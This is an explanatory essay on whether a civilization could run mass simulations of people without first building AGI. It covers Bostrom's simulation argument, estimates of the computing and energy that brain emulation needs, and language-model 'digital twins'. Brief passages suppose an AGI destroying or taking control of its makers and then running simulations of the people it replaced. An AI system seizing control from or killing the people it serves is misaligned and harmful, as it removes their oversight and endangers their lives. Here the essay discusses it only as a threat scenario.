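# Could a civilization run mass simulations of people without first building AGI?

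## What does the question ask, and why does it matter?

Mass simulation means running computer simulations that contain very many people with human-like minds. Nobody yet knows how to put even one human mind on a computer. Philosophers still take the idea seriously, because an advanced civilization could have far more computing power than exists today. It is also a common view of the mind that a sufficiently detailed working copy of a brain would think and feel as the brain does.

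The question is whether any civilization could run mass simulations of people without first building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, software that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do. To simulate people, a civilization needs enormous computers and probably a good understanding of how brains produce thought, and both may also help it build AGI. AGI might then destroy its makers, take control of them or change their society beyond recognition before they simulated anyone. If that happens nearly everywhere, civilizations whose own people run such simulations may be very rare.

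### The simulation argument

Much of the interest in mass simulation comes from one short argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), put it on the web, and a journal version followed in 2003. He coined the term "ancestor simulation" for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, or a variation on it. A civilization at the "posthuman stage", another of his terms, has most of the technologies that physical law and available resources allow, including the capacity for ancestor simulations. The argument's conclusion is that at least one of three propositions is true:

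1. Almost no civilizations at humanity's present level reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. People living now are almost certainly in a simulation.

Bostrom assumes that a computer can be conscious if it runs the right program. He only needs this to hold for a computer that replicates the processes of a human brain in fine detail, for instance neuron by neuron, not for anything that behaves like a person. He then argues that posthuman civilizations could run huge numbers of ancestor simulations with a tiny fraction of their resources. The rest of his argument compares the number of simulated people with the number of people who aren't simulated.

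Let f_p be the fraction of civilizations at humanity's level that reach a posthuman stage, N the average number of ancestor simulations a posthuman civilization runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilization before it reaches that stage. Each simulation replays one such history, so it holds about H people. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations, f_sim, is then:

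f_sim = (f_p × N × H) / (f_p × N × H + H)

The top counts simulated people per civilization, and the bottom adds the H people who lived outside any simulation. H cancels. Since many posthuman civilizations may have no interest in simulating anyone, Bostrom also splits N into f_i, the fraction of them that are interested, and N_i, the average number of simulations the interested ones run:

f_sim = (f_p × f_i × N_i) / (f_p × f_i × N_i + 1)

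Suppose 100 of 1,000 civilizations reach a posthuman stage (f_p = 0.1), one of those 100 is interested in simulating its past (f_i = 0.01), and it runs a million simulations (N_i = 1,000,000). The product of f_p, f_i and N_i is 1,000, which is the ratio of simulated histories to real ones, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. To bring the simulated share down to half, with the other numbers fixed, f_p would have to fall to one in ten thousand. For the first proposition to be true, the odds of reaching the posthuman stage have to be small enough to offset the large number of simulations each success would produce.

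In the last step, Bostrom argues that someone who cannot tell from the inside whether she is simulated should set her probability of being simulated equal to the fraction f_sim.

The formula is flawed because it uses one average, H, for every civilization, as Bostrom himself reported with the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki. Suppose there are only two civilizations. A trillion people live in one, which dies out without simulating anybody. The other reaches a posthuman stage after only a billion people have lived, and it runs ten simulations of its past. The formula puts the simulated share of people at five in six, but the true share is about 1%. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) offers two repairs. The first assumes that civilizations which never run simulations do not have astronomically larger populations than those which do (the paper works through a factor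 of a million). The second counts only people at a particular point in history, such as those born close to the invention of the first fast computer processors. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, a later attempt to put both repairs into formal logic, reports errors in each and proves corrected versions that it describes as much less impressive.

Bostrom and Kulczycki estimate that a non-simulating civilization would need a steady population of 20 billion for some 100 million years to violate the assumption about populations. They think a species would have died out or matured long before then. A civilization that renounced both AGI and simulation, and survived, is the kind of exception they would have to consider.

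Bostrom originally suggested dividing probability roughly evenly among the three propositions. The astronomer David Kipping, in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), merged the first two into a single hypothesis, that nobody ever runs such simulations, and gave that hypothesis and its negation equal starting probabilities. The chance of being simulated then comes out just under 50%, however many simulations the other hypothesis allows. The fact that humanity has not yet run any barely changes this figure. But the figure is near 50% because the calculation starts there. Anyone with evidence about whether civilizations survive to run simulations should start from a different probability, and whether AGI would prevent this is evidence of that kind.

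Another argument for the second proposition is that running simulations could endanger the simulators. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* points out that a civilization cannot be sure it is not itself simulated. If it runs simulations, and its simulated people run more, the nested simulations may overload the computers that run them all, or alarm the owners of those computers, and somebody may switch everything off. Prudent civilizations would therefore abstain, and perhaps most civilizations would. But in the example above, if just one posthuman civilization in ten thousand were reckless enough to run simulations, simulated people would still outnumber unsimulated people ten to one.

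AI appears nowhere in the formula, but it does appear in Bostrom's picture of the simulators. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) imagines superintelligent AI perfecting the tricks that make a simulated world look real with little computing power, and reasons that the simulators would presumably have to be superintelligent to have made such a world. If that is right, a civilization without AGI could not run these simulations. But this is a presumption about how the simulations would be made, and the simulation argument does not depend on it.

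The answer also matters for proposals that rely on simulated worlds to influence AI. Bostrom has described "anthropic capture", in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation behaves in ways it expects its simulators to reward. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) builds on this idea and proposes giving AI systems a worldview in which a creator in an outer reality runs their world to train minds. An AI that weighed such a belief on the evidence would have to consider who could be running these simulations and whether such simulators would ever exist.

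### AGI, emulation and the posthuman stage

Definitions of AGI vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and breaks that down into ten abilities that human psychological tests can measure. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing partly that human cognition is not general. That dispute matters little here, because the worry is about AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, whether or not "general" is the right word for it.

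The answer also depends on whether a copied human brain counts as AGI. A faithful copy of a well-educated adult's brain would pass the Hendrycks test by construction. If it counted as AGI, any civilization that simulated people by copying brains would have built AGI by definition, and the question would be trivial. So AGI has to mean engineered software, with copied brains in a separate category. This definition leaves open whether a society of copied brains could be as dangerous as AGI.

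Such a copy is usually called a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's wiring and dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation, using "simulation" in a narrower sense than it has in "mass simulation". They call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by running the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Researchers may also build partial emulations, which reproduce some of the brain's mechanisms but not a whole person, and engineers could borrow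 from these without emulating anyone.

A civilization that can run simulations but has no AGI still counts toward f_p. Human brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible, so AGI is presumably among the technologies a fully mature civilization could have, and a civilization that held it back would have a gap in its technology. But Bostrom's definition of the posthuman stage requires only most of the possible technologies, and the argument depends on just one of them, the ability to simulate.

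### Losing the makers and losing the civilization

An existential catastrophe, in the broad sense, is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes disasters that leave survivors, such as a totalitarian regime that never ends or a war after which advanced civilization never returns. For a civilization elsewhere, the same definition applies to its own species.

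Even extinction is not a simple case. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that the disappearance of humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if intelligent, sentient successors replace them, even if those successors are AI. She adds that a takeover by AI without feelings might not count as a catastrophe either, provided the AI went on to create great numbers of beings with good lives. Simulated people could be such beings.

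Bostrom's 2001 wording does not distinguish the loss of the human species from the loss of its civilization. His first proposition concerns the extinction of the species, and his notation has a single term, DOOM, for humanity dying out before the posthuman stage. His leading example of a dangerous technology is self-replicating nanobots that eat everything on the planet's surface. That disaster would end both the species and the civilization, leaving nobody to simulate anything. By 2009, in *The Simulation Argument: some explanations*, he was writing of civilizations that go extinct before "technological maturity".

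An AGI that killed its makers might keep their power stations and factories, build far larger computers, and run simulations of the people it had replaced, whether to study them or for some other purpose. DOOM would have come true, because the species would be extinct, yet the simulations would exist. Bostrom argues in his FAQ that if hazards destroy practically every advanced civilization, the first proposition becomes more likely and the other two less likely. This is true of hazards such as nanobots or a final war, but it is true of AGI only if the AI doesn't run simulations either.

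Whether a civilization could run mass simulations of people without first building AGI is a separate question from whether anyone would ever run them. If AGI is required, a civilization could still build it and then run the simulations.

### Four readings of the question

Even with the terms fixed, the question can mean four different things.

The question may be only whether it is physically possible for a civilization to run mass simulations of people without first building AGI. If so, a single possible civilization with an unusual history would be enough to answer "yes", such as one that banned AI research early and put its effort into scanning brains. To answer "no", one would have to show that simulating people requires AGI, or that nobody could assemble the means to do it without AGI following at once.

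A forecaster would more likely want to know whether a civilization would probably develop mass simulations before AGI. This depends on how fast brain science, computing and AI advance relative to one another, and on how much each helps the others. Human history is one case, and it is still unfinished. The answer affects f_p, and the numerical example showed that even a small probability there can have a large effect.

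A civilization may only need to delay AGI to run mass simulations, and delaying it is much easier than avoiding it forever. If it runs the simulations during the delay, those simulated lives will have happened whatever happens to the civilization afterwards. Once the hardware existed, the delay could be short, since on Bostrom's figures a planet-sized computer would finish an ancestor simulation in under a ten-millionth of a second. But building that hardware could take much longer, and the civilization would have to do it without AGI.

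On the strictest reading, the civilization must also avoid a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, an emulated person who had taken over the world, or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. A singleton may be benign and may allow plenty of variety beneath it, but LessWrong's *Singleton* notes that it may also wipe out the civilization when it comes to power.

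A singleton matters to mass simulation because its refusal can stop simulations everywhere, whereas among many rich and independent parties, one enthusiast is enough to get them run. The condition that there be no singleton is also in tension with the demand that AGI never be built. Keeping every laboratory in a civilization from ever building AGI is a global coordination problem, and Bostrom takes all singletons to share the power to solve such problems. A civilization that enforced a permanent ban might therefore have become a singleton by doing so, while one that only delayed AGI might not.

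## How much computing and energy would mass simulation take?

On each of these readings, the civilization has to build the computers before it can simulate anyone, so the size of those computers helps determine how long it must do without AGI. For a civilization that can turn planets into computers, the computing and energy needed are trivial. With the AI chips of the mid-2020s, simulating a billion people would take hundreds of times as much energy as humanity now uses. Most of that gap comes from uncertainty about how much of a brain's detail a computer has to reproduce and how efficient computers can become.

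### Bostrom's estimate

The simulation argument requires only a rough estimate of the computing needed for an ancestor simulation. Bostrom gets one by multiplying four numbers: the roughly 100 billion people who have lived, 50 years per person, the number of seconds in a year, and the 10^14 to 10^17 operations he assumes a computer needs to reproduce one second of one brain's activity. The low figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked out how much computing it takes to do the job of a well-understood piece of nervous tissue in the retina and scaled that up to the whole brain. The high figure comes from multiplying the number of synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, by how often they carry a signal.

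A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so:

Total time lived = 10^11 people × 50 years × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 seconds

Total cost = 1.6 × 10^20 seconds × (10^14 to 10^17) operations per second ≈ 10^34 to 10^37 operations

Bostrom's published estimates are lower. In his 2001 note, he used 3 million seconds per year, about a tenth of the correct figure, and his result of 10^32 to 10^35 operations is another ten times lower than his inputs give. The 2003 journal version gives 10^33 to 10^36, which is still ten times too low. The online essay *Simulation Inferences* uses that 2003 range.

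The mistake matters little given the power of the computer Bostrom has in mind. He cites a rough estimate that a machine with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. Even at the top of the corrected range, such a machine could perform enough operations to simulate all of human history about 60,000 times every second.

But a single history would take much longer than that to run from start to finish. Light takes about 40 milliseconds to cross a planet the size of Earth, so the far sides of such a machine could not exchange a signal in the time Bostrom allows. Each moment of a simulated history also depends on the one before it, however many processors the machine has. A planet-sized computer would complete its huge number of histories by running them in parallel. A civilization hoping to finish an ancestor simulation during a short delay before AGI would therefore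 need fast simulated brains as well as a lot of hardware.

### What one emulated person needs

Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs per second. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating whole brains. Their estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s because nobody knew how much biological detail an emulation needs, and nobody knows now. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needed for two specific models. The simple one treats each neuron as a leaky store of electric charge that fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five connected compartments, tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane, and includes the way synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds with use.

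The detailed model recalculates everything 10,000 times per simulated second. Each synapse takes about eight operations each time, or 80,000 FLOP/s, and a human brain has around 170 trillion synapses. Running one brain in real time therefore takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The 86 billion neurons account for only 2% of this. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of the same work, rounds the figure to 10^19 FLOP/s and gives a memory requirement of one to three petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

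AI computing capacity is often measured in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The H100's advertised speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s applies to multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in AI but little of it in a brain model. On a brain model's irregular arithmetic, the chip can reach perhaps 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so one brain would need about 200,000 chips. Moving the data would require more chips than the arithmetic does. Reading the state of every synapse 10,000 times a second would use the full memory bandwidth of about nine million H100s. Reusing data efficiently could reduce that number, but probably not below 400,000.

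Most of that work is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second and nearly every synapse update happens when no signal has arrived. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. This cuts the arithmetic for synapses by a factor of several hundred, but the neurons still need constant updating, and signals arriving at scattered places in memory slow the chips down. A realistic speedup for the whole model is tenfold to fiftyfold, and using less precise numbers doubles the speed again.

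Neither model includes the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so a person emulated this way could never learn anything new. Simulating a life requires these changes, which roughly double both the computing and the computer memory needed. After all these adjustments, simulating one person takes between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, which is not far above the top of Bostrom's range.

Memory determines the number of chips. The state of every synapse has to stay in fast memory even while the synapse is idle, which takes 1 to 3.5 petabytes per person. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so simulating one person would take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as a reasonable middle figure. The lower figures depend on engineers being able to delete most of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has yet shown in a model of this kind.

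Progress in chips will help less here than elsewhere, because memory has improved much more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with the recent American supercomputer El Capitan, which has about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory.

The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that adjust whole regions of the brain at once, and some researchers think a faithful neuron model may need hundreds of compartments. With 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That would take around 230,000 chips per person, with arithmetic again the limit. These figures all exclude the computing needed to fit the model to a real brain, and they assume brain data that nobody yet has.

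On hardware of this kind, a simulation could run at about five times normal speed at most, however many chips the civilization owned. The chips must all finish one step before any of them starts the next, and at normal speed a step lasts 100 microseconds. At five times normal speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds. Calculating the neurons takes about 11 of those, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times normal speed, a step would last 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculation. Replaying the last century would therefore take at least 20 years, and replaying the roughly 300,000 years of human existence would take at least 60,000. Present attempts are far slower. In 2024 Lu and colleagues ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of the speed of a living brain.

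Discussions of AI often use a much lower figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, which would nominally take one H100 instead of 20,000. It comes from a 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated how much computing would be enough to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software. An emulation, however, has to reproduce how a particular brain does those tasks. Software that matched the brain at everything with 10^15 FLOP/s, without copying it, would be very close to AGI, so a civilization avoiding AGI can't simply assume that the lower figure would be enough.

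### The cost at three scales

Emulating one person in real time would take 20,000 H100s. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they would draw up to 14 megawatts, before cooling and networking. The total depends on how many people the civilization simulates, which could range from a thousand to a billion to everyone who has ever lived.

At the thousand-person scale, the civilization needs 20 million H100-equivalents and 14 gigawatts of power, about the output of 14 large nuclear reactors. The world had roughly 18 million H100-equivalents of AI chips at the end of 2025, and forecasters expected that number to more than double in 2026. Humanity could therefore come close to this scale with hardware it already has, if it knew how to emulate anyone and was willing to stop using those chips for AI. This is a problem for a civilization trying to avoid AGI, because the same chips can train AI.

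Simulating a billion people would take 20 trillion chips and 1.4 × 10^16 watts. That is about 700 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy (about 2 × 10^13 watts) and about a twelfth of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Machines giving off that much heat on the ground would warm the planet dangerously, so they would probably have to be in space. The chips' fast memory would total about 2 × 10^24 bytes, over a hundred times the 16 zettabytes (1.6 × 10^22 bytes) that Zanichelli and colleagues give for all the world's digital storage in 2025.

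The requirement for simulating everyone who has ever lived is easier to express as energy than as power, because the lives need not run at the same time. Multiplying 14 megawatts per person by the 1.6 × 10^20 seconds that people have lived in total gives about 2 × 10^27 joules. The Sun gives off that much in six seconds. But a civilization with only the billion-person machine would need 5,000 years to simulate all those lives in real time.

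Simulating a thousand people would be a large industrial project, but simulating a billion at present efficiency would require an energy industry on a far larger scale. The time needed to build that industry matters a great deal for a civilization trying to run mass simulations before AGI.

### How far better hardware could cut the cost

These figures are based on AI chips, which weren't designed for emulating brains. Memory requirements determine the number of chips, so much of their arithmetic capacity would go unused. A purpose-built machine with more memory per processor could probably use a good deal less power without any new physics.

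*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that conventional chips could reach at most around 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, roughly 200 times better than chips at the time. The estimate adds up the energy a chip loses in switching its transistors, in driving signals along its wires and through leakage. It applies to very low-precision arithmetic, and memory and communication would have to improve as much for an emulation to get the full benefit. If they did, emulating one person would take 70 kilowatts, and emulating a billion would take about three and a half times the world's present energy use.

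A living brain runs on about 20 watts, some 700,000 times less than the 20,000 chips. A machine that supports a human mind on that little power is therefore physically possible, whatever the limits of conventional chips, but nobody knows how to build one that can also load and run a chosen person.

Below that lies a limit from thermodynamics, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified. Erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

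E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. An ordinary processor throws away many intermediate results in each operation. If it erases a thousand bits each time, an emulation running at 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s would need at least 2 watts.

| Hardware | One person | A thousand people | A billion people | Every life so far |
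|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips of the mid-2020s | 14 MW | 14 GW | 1.4 × 10^16 W | 2 × 10^27 J |
| Estimated limit of conventional chips | 70 kW | 70 MW | 7 × 10^13 W | 10^25 J |
| As efficient as a living brain | 20 W | 20 kW | 2 × 10^10 W | 3 × 10^21 J |
| Landauer's limit, 1,000 bits per operation | 2 W | 2 kW | 2 × 10^9 W | 3 × 10^20 J |

On hardware as efficient as a brain, simulating a billion people would take only 20 gigawatts, not much more than simulating a thousand people would take on present chips. Simulating every human life so far would take about as much energy as the world now uses in five years. So whether a civilization needs a new energy industry to simulate a billion people depends heavily on whether it can first build much more efficient computers.

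Landauer's limit falls with temperature, so a computer in deep space could use less energy for each bit it erases. A "reversible" computer that avoids erasing information could in principle get below the limit, though it would still have to erase some information to correct errors.

The same limit also applies to Bostrom's planet-sized computer. At 10^42 operations per second, with a thousand bits erased in each, it would give off about 3 × 10^24 watts, nearly 1% of the Sun's output. To shed that much heat, a body the size of Jupiter would have to be almost as hot as the Sun's surface, far too hot for a computer that runs at room temperature. The machine would have to compute reversibly, be spread over a much larger area or run far more slowly. At a millionth of the speed, it could still do enough operations to simulate all of human history every 16 seconds, by the corrected top estimate.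 Bostrom's conclusion that a mature civilization could run huge numbers of ancestor simulations therefore still holds, but it is little guide to what a civilization could run before it matures.

### Why the cost depends on fidelity

The computing power needed to simulate even a video game rises steeply with the level of detail. According to *Simulation Inferences*, an early program for playing Nintendo games on a personal computer ran on a 25 MHz processor, with some inaccuracies, while a much more accurate one needed 1,600 MHz. A model that reproduces every transistor of the 1972 game *Pong*, which has only two paddles and a ball, runs at no more than ten frames a second on a 3,000 MHz processor.

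Estimates vary far more for brains. At 10^30 FLOP/s per brain, the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 range, simulating a single human history would occupy the planet-sized computer for five years, even if it could run at full speed. If minds depended on that much detail, ancestor simulations would require a lot of computing even for a mature civilization, and a younger one would be unable to run mass simulations.

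The world around the people can cost far more than the people themselves. The astrophysicist Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, worked out what it would take to simulate that world physically. He starts from the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of space can hold:

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

I is the information in bits, E is the energy in the region (including the energy equivalent of its mass), R is the region's radius, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Multiplying I by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, gives the least energy needed to write the information down once.

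Simulating the visible universe would take about 10^30 times more energy than it contains. Simulating Earth alone would take about as much energy as a whole globular cluster, a ball of hundreds of thousands of stars, would release if converted entirely into energy. The simulator would need roughly that much again at every step of the simulation.

Vazza then tries a coarser Earth, just detailed enough to agree with experiments. He bases the resolution on the most energetic neutrinos detected so far, because neutrinos pass through the whole planet. This Earth needs about 1.65 × 10^51 bits, and encoding them takes only as much energy as the Sun puts out in two minutes. But to follow such a neutrino, the simulation would have to advance in steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, so even a black hole computing at the limits of physics would need more than a million years to simulate one second.

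If the arithmetic is right, no civilization in a universe like ours, even one with AGI, can simulate a planet at that resolution everywhere at once, because the limits come from physics. But Vazza's coarse simulation of Earth would hold about 10^25 times as much information as emulations of all eight billion people on it. Almost all of the resources would go into simulating rock, water and air that nobody is looking at.

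Bostrom replies in his FAQ that a simulation needs to include only enough to look real to the people inside it, just as a video game draws only what a player can see. Edge and Brown (2026) also answered Vazza in a commentary with the same title as his paper, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* explains the objection that Vazza estimates what it would take to simulate a planet's physics, while the simulation argument is about people's experiences.

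Vazza accepts that simulating a single brain and feeding it a hallucination would meet no obvious physical limit. With many brains, he argues, the simulator needs a consistent world for them to share, and once the simulated people start doing experiments, that world soon has to be as detailed as the full Earth simulation he finds infeasible. He doesn't calculate this growth, and his own example of a neutrino detector suggests that he overstates it. To satisfy the physicists, a simulator has to produce detector readings with the right pattern, which doesn't require following a neutrino through the Earth's core in steps of 10^-32 seconds. Physicists already generate artificial detector data on ordinary computers when they design experiments and analyse results.

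Some parts of a simulated world are harder to fake because people can check them independently. Bostrom's main example is computers, which a simulation may have to represent down to their individual logic elements. In 2001 he thought this was not a great problem because the world had so little computing power, but he added that machines might eventually take more computing to simulate than brains. Machines are catching up. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could together perform about 2 × 10^22 operations per second, or about 2% of the 8 × 10^23 that eight billion brains need on his lowest figure. A simulation of the Middle Ages would have no computers to simulate.

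Someone or something also has to decide which details of the simulated world to fill in and keep them consistent. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI doing this. Without one, a civilization might have to compute more of the world by brute force, and nobody has worked out how much more for a simulation of an era in which people do science.

The people in a mass simulation could know that they were simulated and live in a world with the physics of a video game. Bostrom estimates that a person's senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second. That is tiny compared with the 10^17 or more operations per second that a detailed brain emulation needs, so nearly all the computing would go to simulating their brains.

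## Can people be simulated without building AGI?

Whether a civilization that simulates people has already built AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined, but also on how the civilization makes its simulated people and who looks after the world they live in. A computer that runs a whole human brain also runs a mind that can reason, plan and learn, which suggests that simulating people this way already amounts to building AGI.

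### Is a simulated person an AGI?

The argument has three premises:

1. A mass simulation of people contains human-like minds running on computers.
2. Human-like minds can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive work humans do.
3. Anything on a computer that can do nearly all that work is AGI.

If all three are true, nobody can simulate people without building AGI. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses similar reasoning to conclude that human-level AI is coming. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI.

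Some philosophers deny that a computer could have a human-like mind. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a program could reproduce everything a brain does without having a mind. Chalmers points out that a system that behaves intelligently would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. So if Searle and Block are right, a civilization that ran such a program would have AGI but no simulated people.

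The claim about cognitive work is truer of a population than of a single person. An emulated farmer could not perform surgery or prove theorems, and might never learn to. But software can be copied, and in *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expects copies to train for any trade that pays enough to cover the cost of training. Copies of a few able people could supply most kinds of work. People sealed inside a simulated world would do no work for anyone outside it, but the simulation's owners could connect them to the outside at any time.

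The remaining question is how to define AGI. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the physicist Daniel Eth counts brain emulation as one of three kinds of AGI, along with software designed from scratch and software loosely based on the brain. On his definition, the third premise is true. If AGI means engineered software, the premise is false and the argument fails.

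Copied minds aren't dangerous in all the same ways as engineered ones, so there is a good reason to exclude them from the definition of AGI. Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if its makers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning probably are extendible, but brain emulation isn't clearly so, because a better emulation is just a more exact copy of the same person. Chalmers still thinks emulation would probably lead to superhuman AI before long, since emulated researchers, working fast or in large numbers, could find an extendible method. But they would have to look for one first, and a civilization might be able to stop them.

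### Copying a brain or simulating its atoms

A civilization could emulate a person without understanding intelligence. Hanson explained why to the science journalist John Horgan, with a software analogy, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Someone who wants to run an old program on a new computer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. To write the emulator, she has to understand the old computer but not the program.

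In a brain, the neurons and synapses correspond to the old computer. Researchers would first learn how each kind of small unit responds to its neighbours. They would then take a brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the resulting model. They could do this while knowing very little about how billions of units together produce a thought. Hanson thinks a good enough model of each unit must exist, because the units interact in limited ways and brains keep working through small disturbances, but he allows that it may be hard to find. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, also see little need to understand the system as a whole.

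Eth agrees that emulation requires knowing the brain's details, while brain-inspired AGI requires understanding concepts. But he thinks the details will be very hard to get. Neurons compute in their branches as well as their cell bodies, about 200 less common chemicals adjust how neurons interact, and some signals bypass the synapses. He doubts that researchers could learn enough from slices of dead brain and experiments on isolated neurons, and expects them to need tiny probes inside living brains.

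Engineers would also find it hard to repair a copy they did not understand. Hanson expects most early copies to go mad because of an important error in the model, such as in how hormones regulate emotion. An engineer who knew only how the parts worked would struggle to tell which one was modeled wrongly.

A simulated brain could also be partly copied and partly engineered. If a scan leaves gaps, engineers may fill them with averages from other brains, and they might end up with a generic human brain that doesn't match any particular person's. Eth places this somewhere between emulation and brain-inspired AGI. Such a brain would still owe its abilities mostly to evolution, but the more of it the engineers designed themselves, the harder it would be to say that they had not built AGI.

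A civilization with enough computing power could simulate people with even less neuroscience. Chalmers argues that a computer can simulate microscopic physics to any desired accuracy, so it can in principle simulate any machine, including a brain. Its researchers would not need to know what a synapse does, because the synapse's behaviour would follow from the behaviour of its atoms.

The cost would be enormous. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and contains roughly 10^26 atoms. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, because atoms vibrate so quickly. If each atom takes a thousand operations per step, then one brain in real time needs:

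10^26 atoms × 10^15 steps per second × 10^3 operations ≈ 10^44 operations per second

That is a hundred times the capacity of Bostrom's planet-sized computer, and about 10^26 times what a neuron-level emulation needs. The estimate also uses simplified forces between atoms, and solving the quantum equations behind those forces would take far more computation. There are many levels of detail between neurons and atoms, and each finer level requires less knowledge of the brain but more computation.

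The simulation would also need a starting point, and no scanner can record the position of every atom in a living brain. A fertilised egg has billions of times fewer atoms, so the civilization might start with one and simulate a child growing up. It would then have to simulate a womb, a body and years of upbringing. Computers that large would also create a risk of building AGI. Eth warns that vast computing resources might let someone produce it by brute force, or by evolving programs, without understanding the result.

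### Imitating people with language models

Language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing, can imitate people with far fewer resources. In 2026, Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, told the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, that these models are in a sense brain simulators, though not emulations.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how well a model can imitate particular people. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers, holding back the questions they meant to test. They then asked it to answer questions from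 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. (The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.)

The model gave the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the model came fairly close to the best anyone could expect. It did much worse on the economic games, which test what people do with money more than what they say about themselves. Its predictions there were no better than assuming everybody would make the average choice.

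Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used a language model to make a "digital twin" of each of 1,784 people from that person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. On a typical question, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.20.

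Most of the twins' accuracy therefore came from capturing what people in general are like. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that a model can achieve a low average error on personality questionnaires by staying close to typical scores. But Park and colleagues found some real individuality. Their best simulations agreed with the person they imitated 73% of the time and with a generic simulated respondent 64% of the time, while simulations based only on demographic facts were closer to the generic respondent.

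Imitations like these need very little computing. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) runs on a laptop and correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, whereas emulating a person would take around 20,000 AI chips. But answering surveys is a small part of what people do. To imitate an engineer through a working day, a model would have to do engineering. Simulations therefore get closer to AGI as they get better at imitating whole people, and a model that could imitate every kind of worker that well would be AGI, because it could do nearly all human cognitive work.

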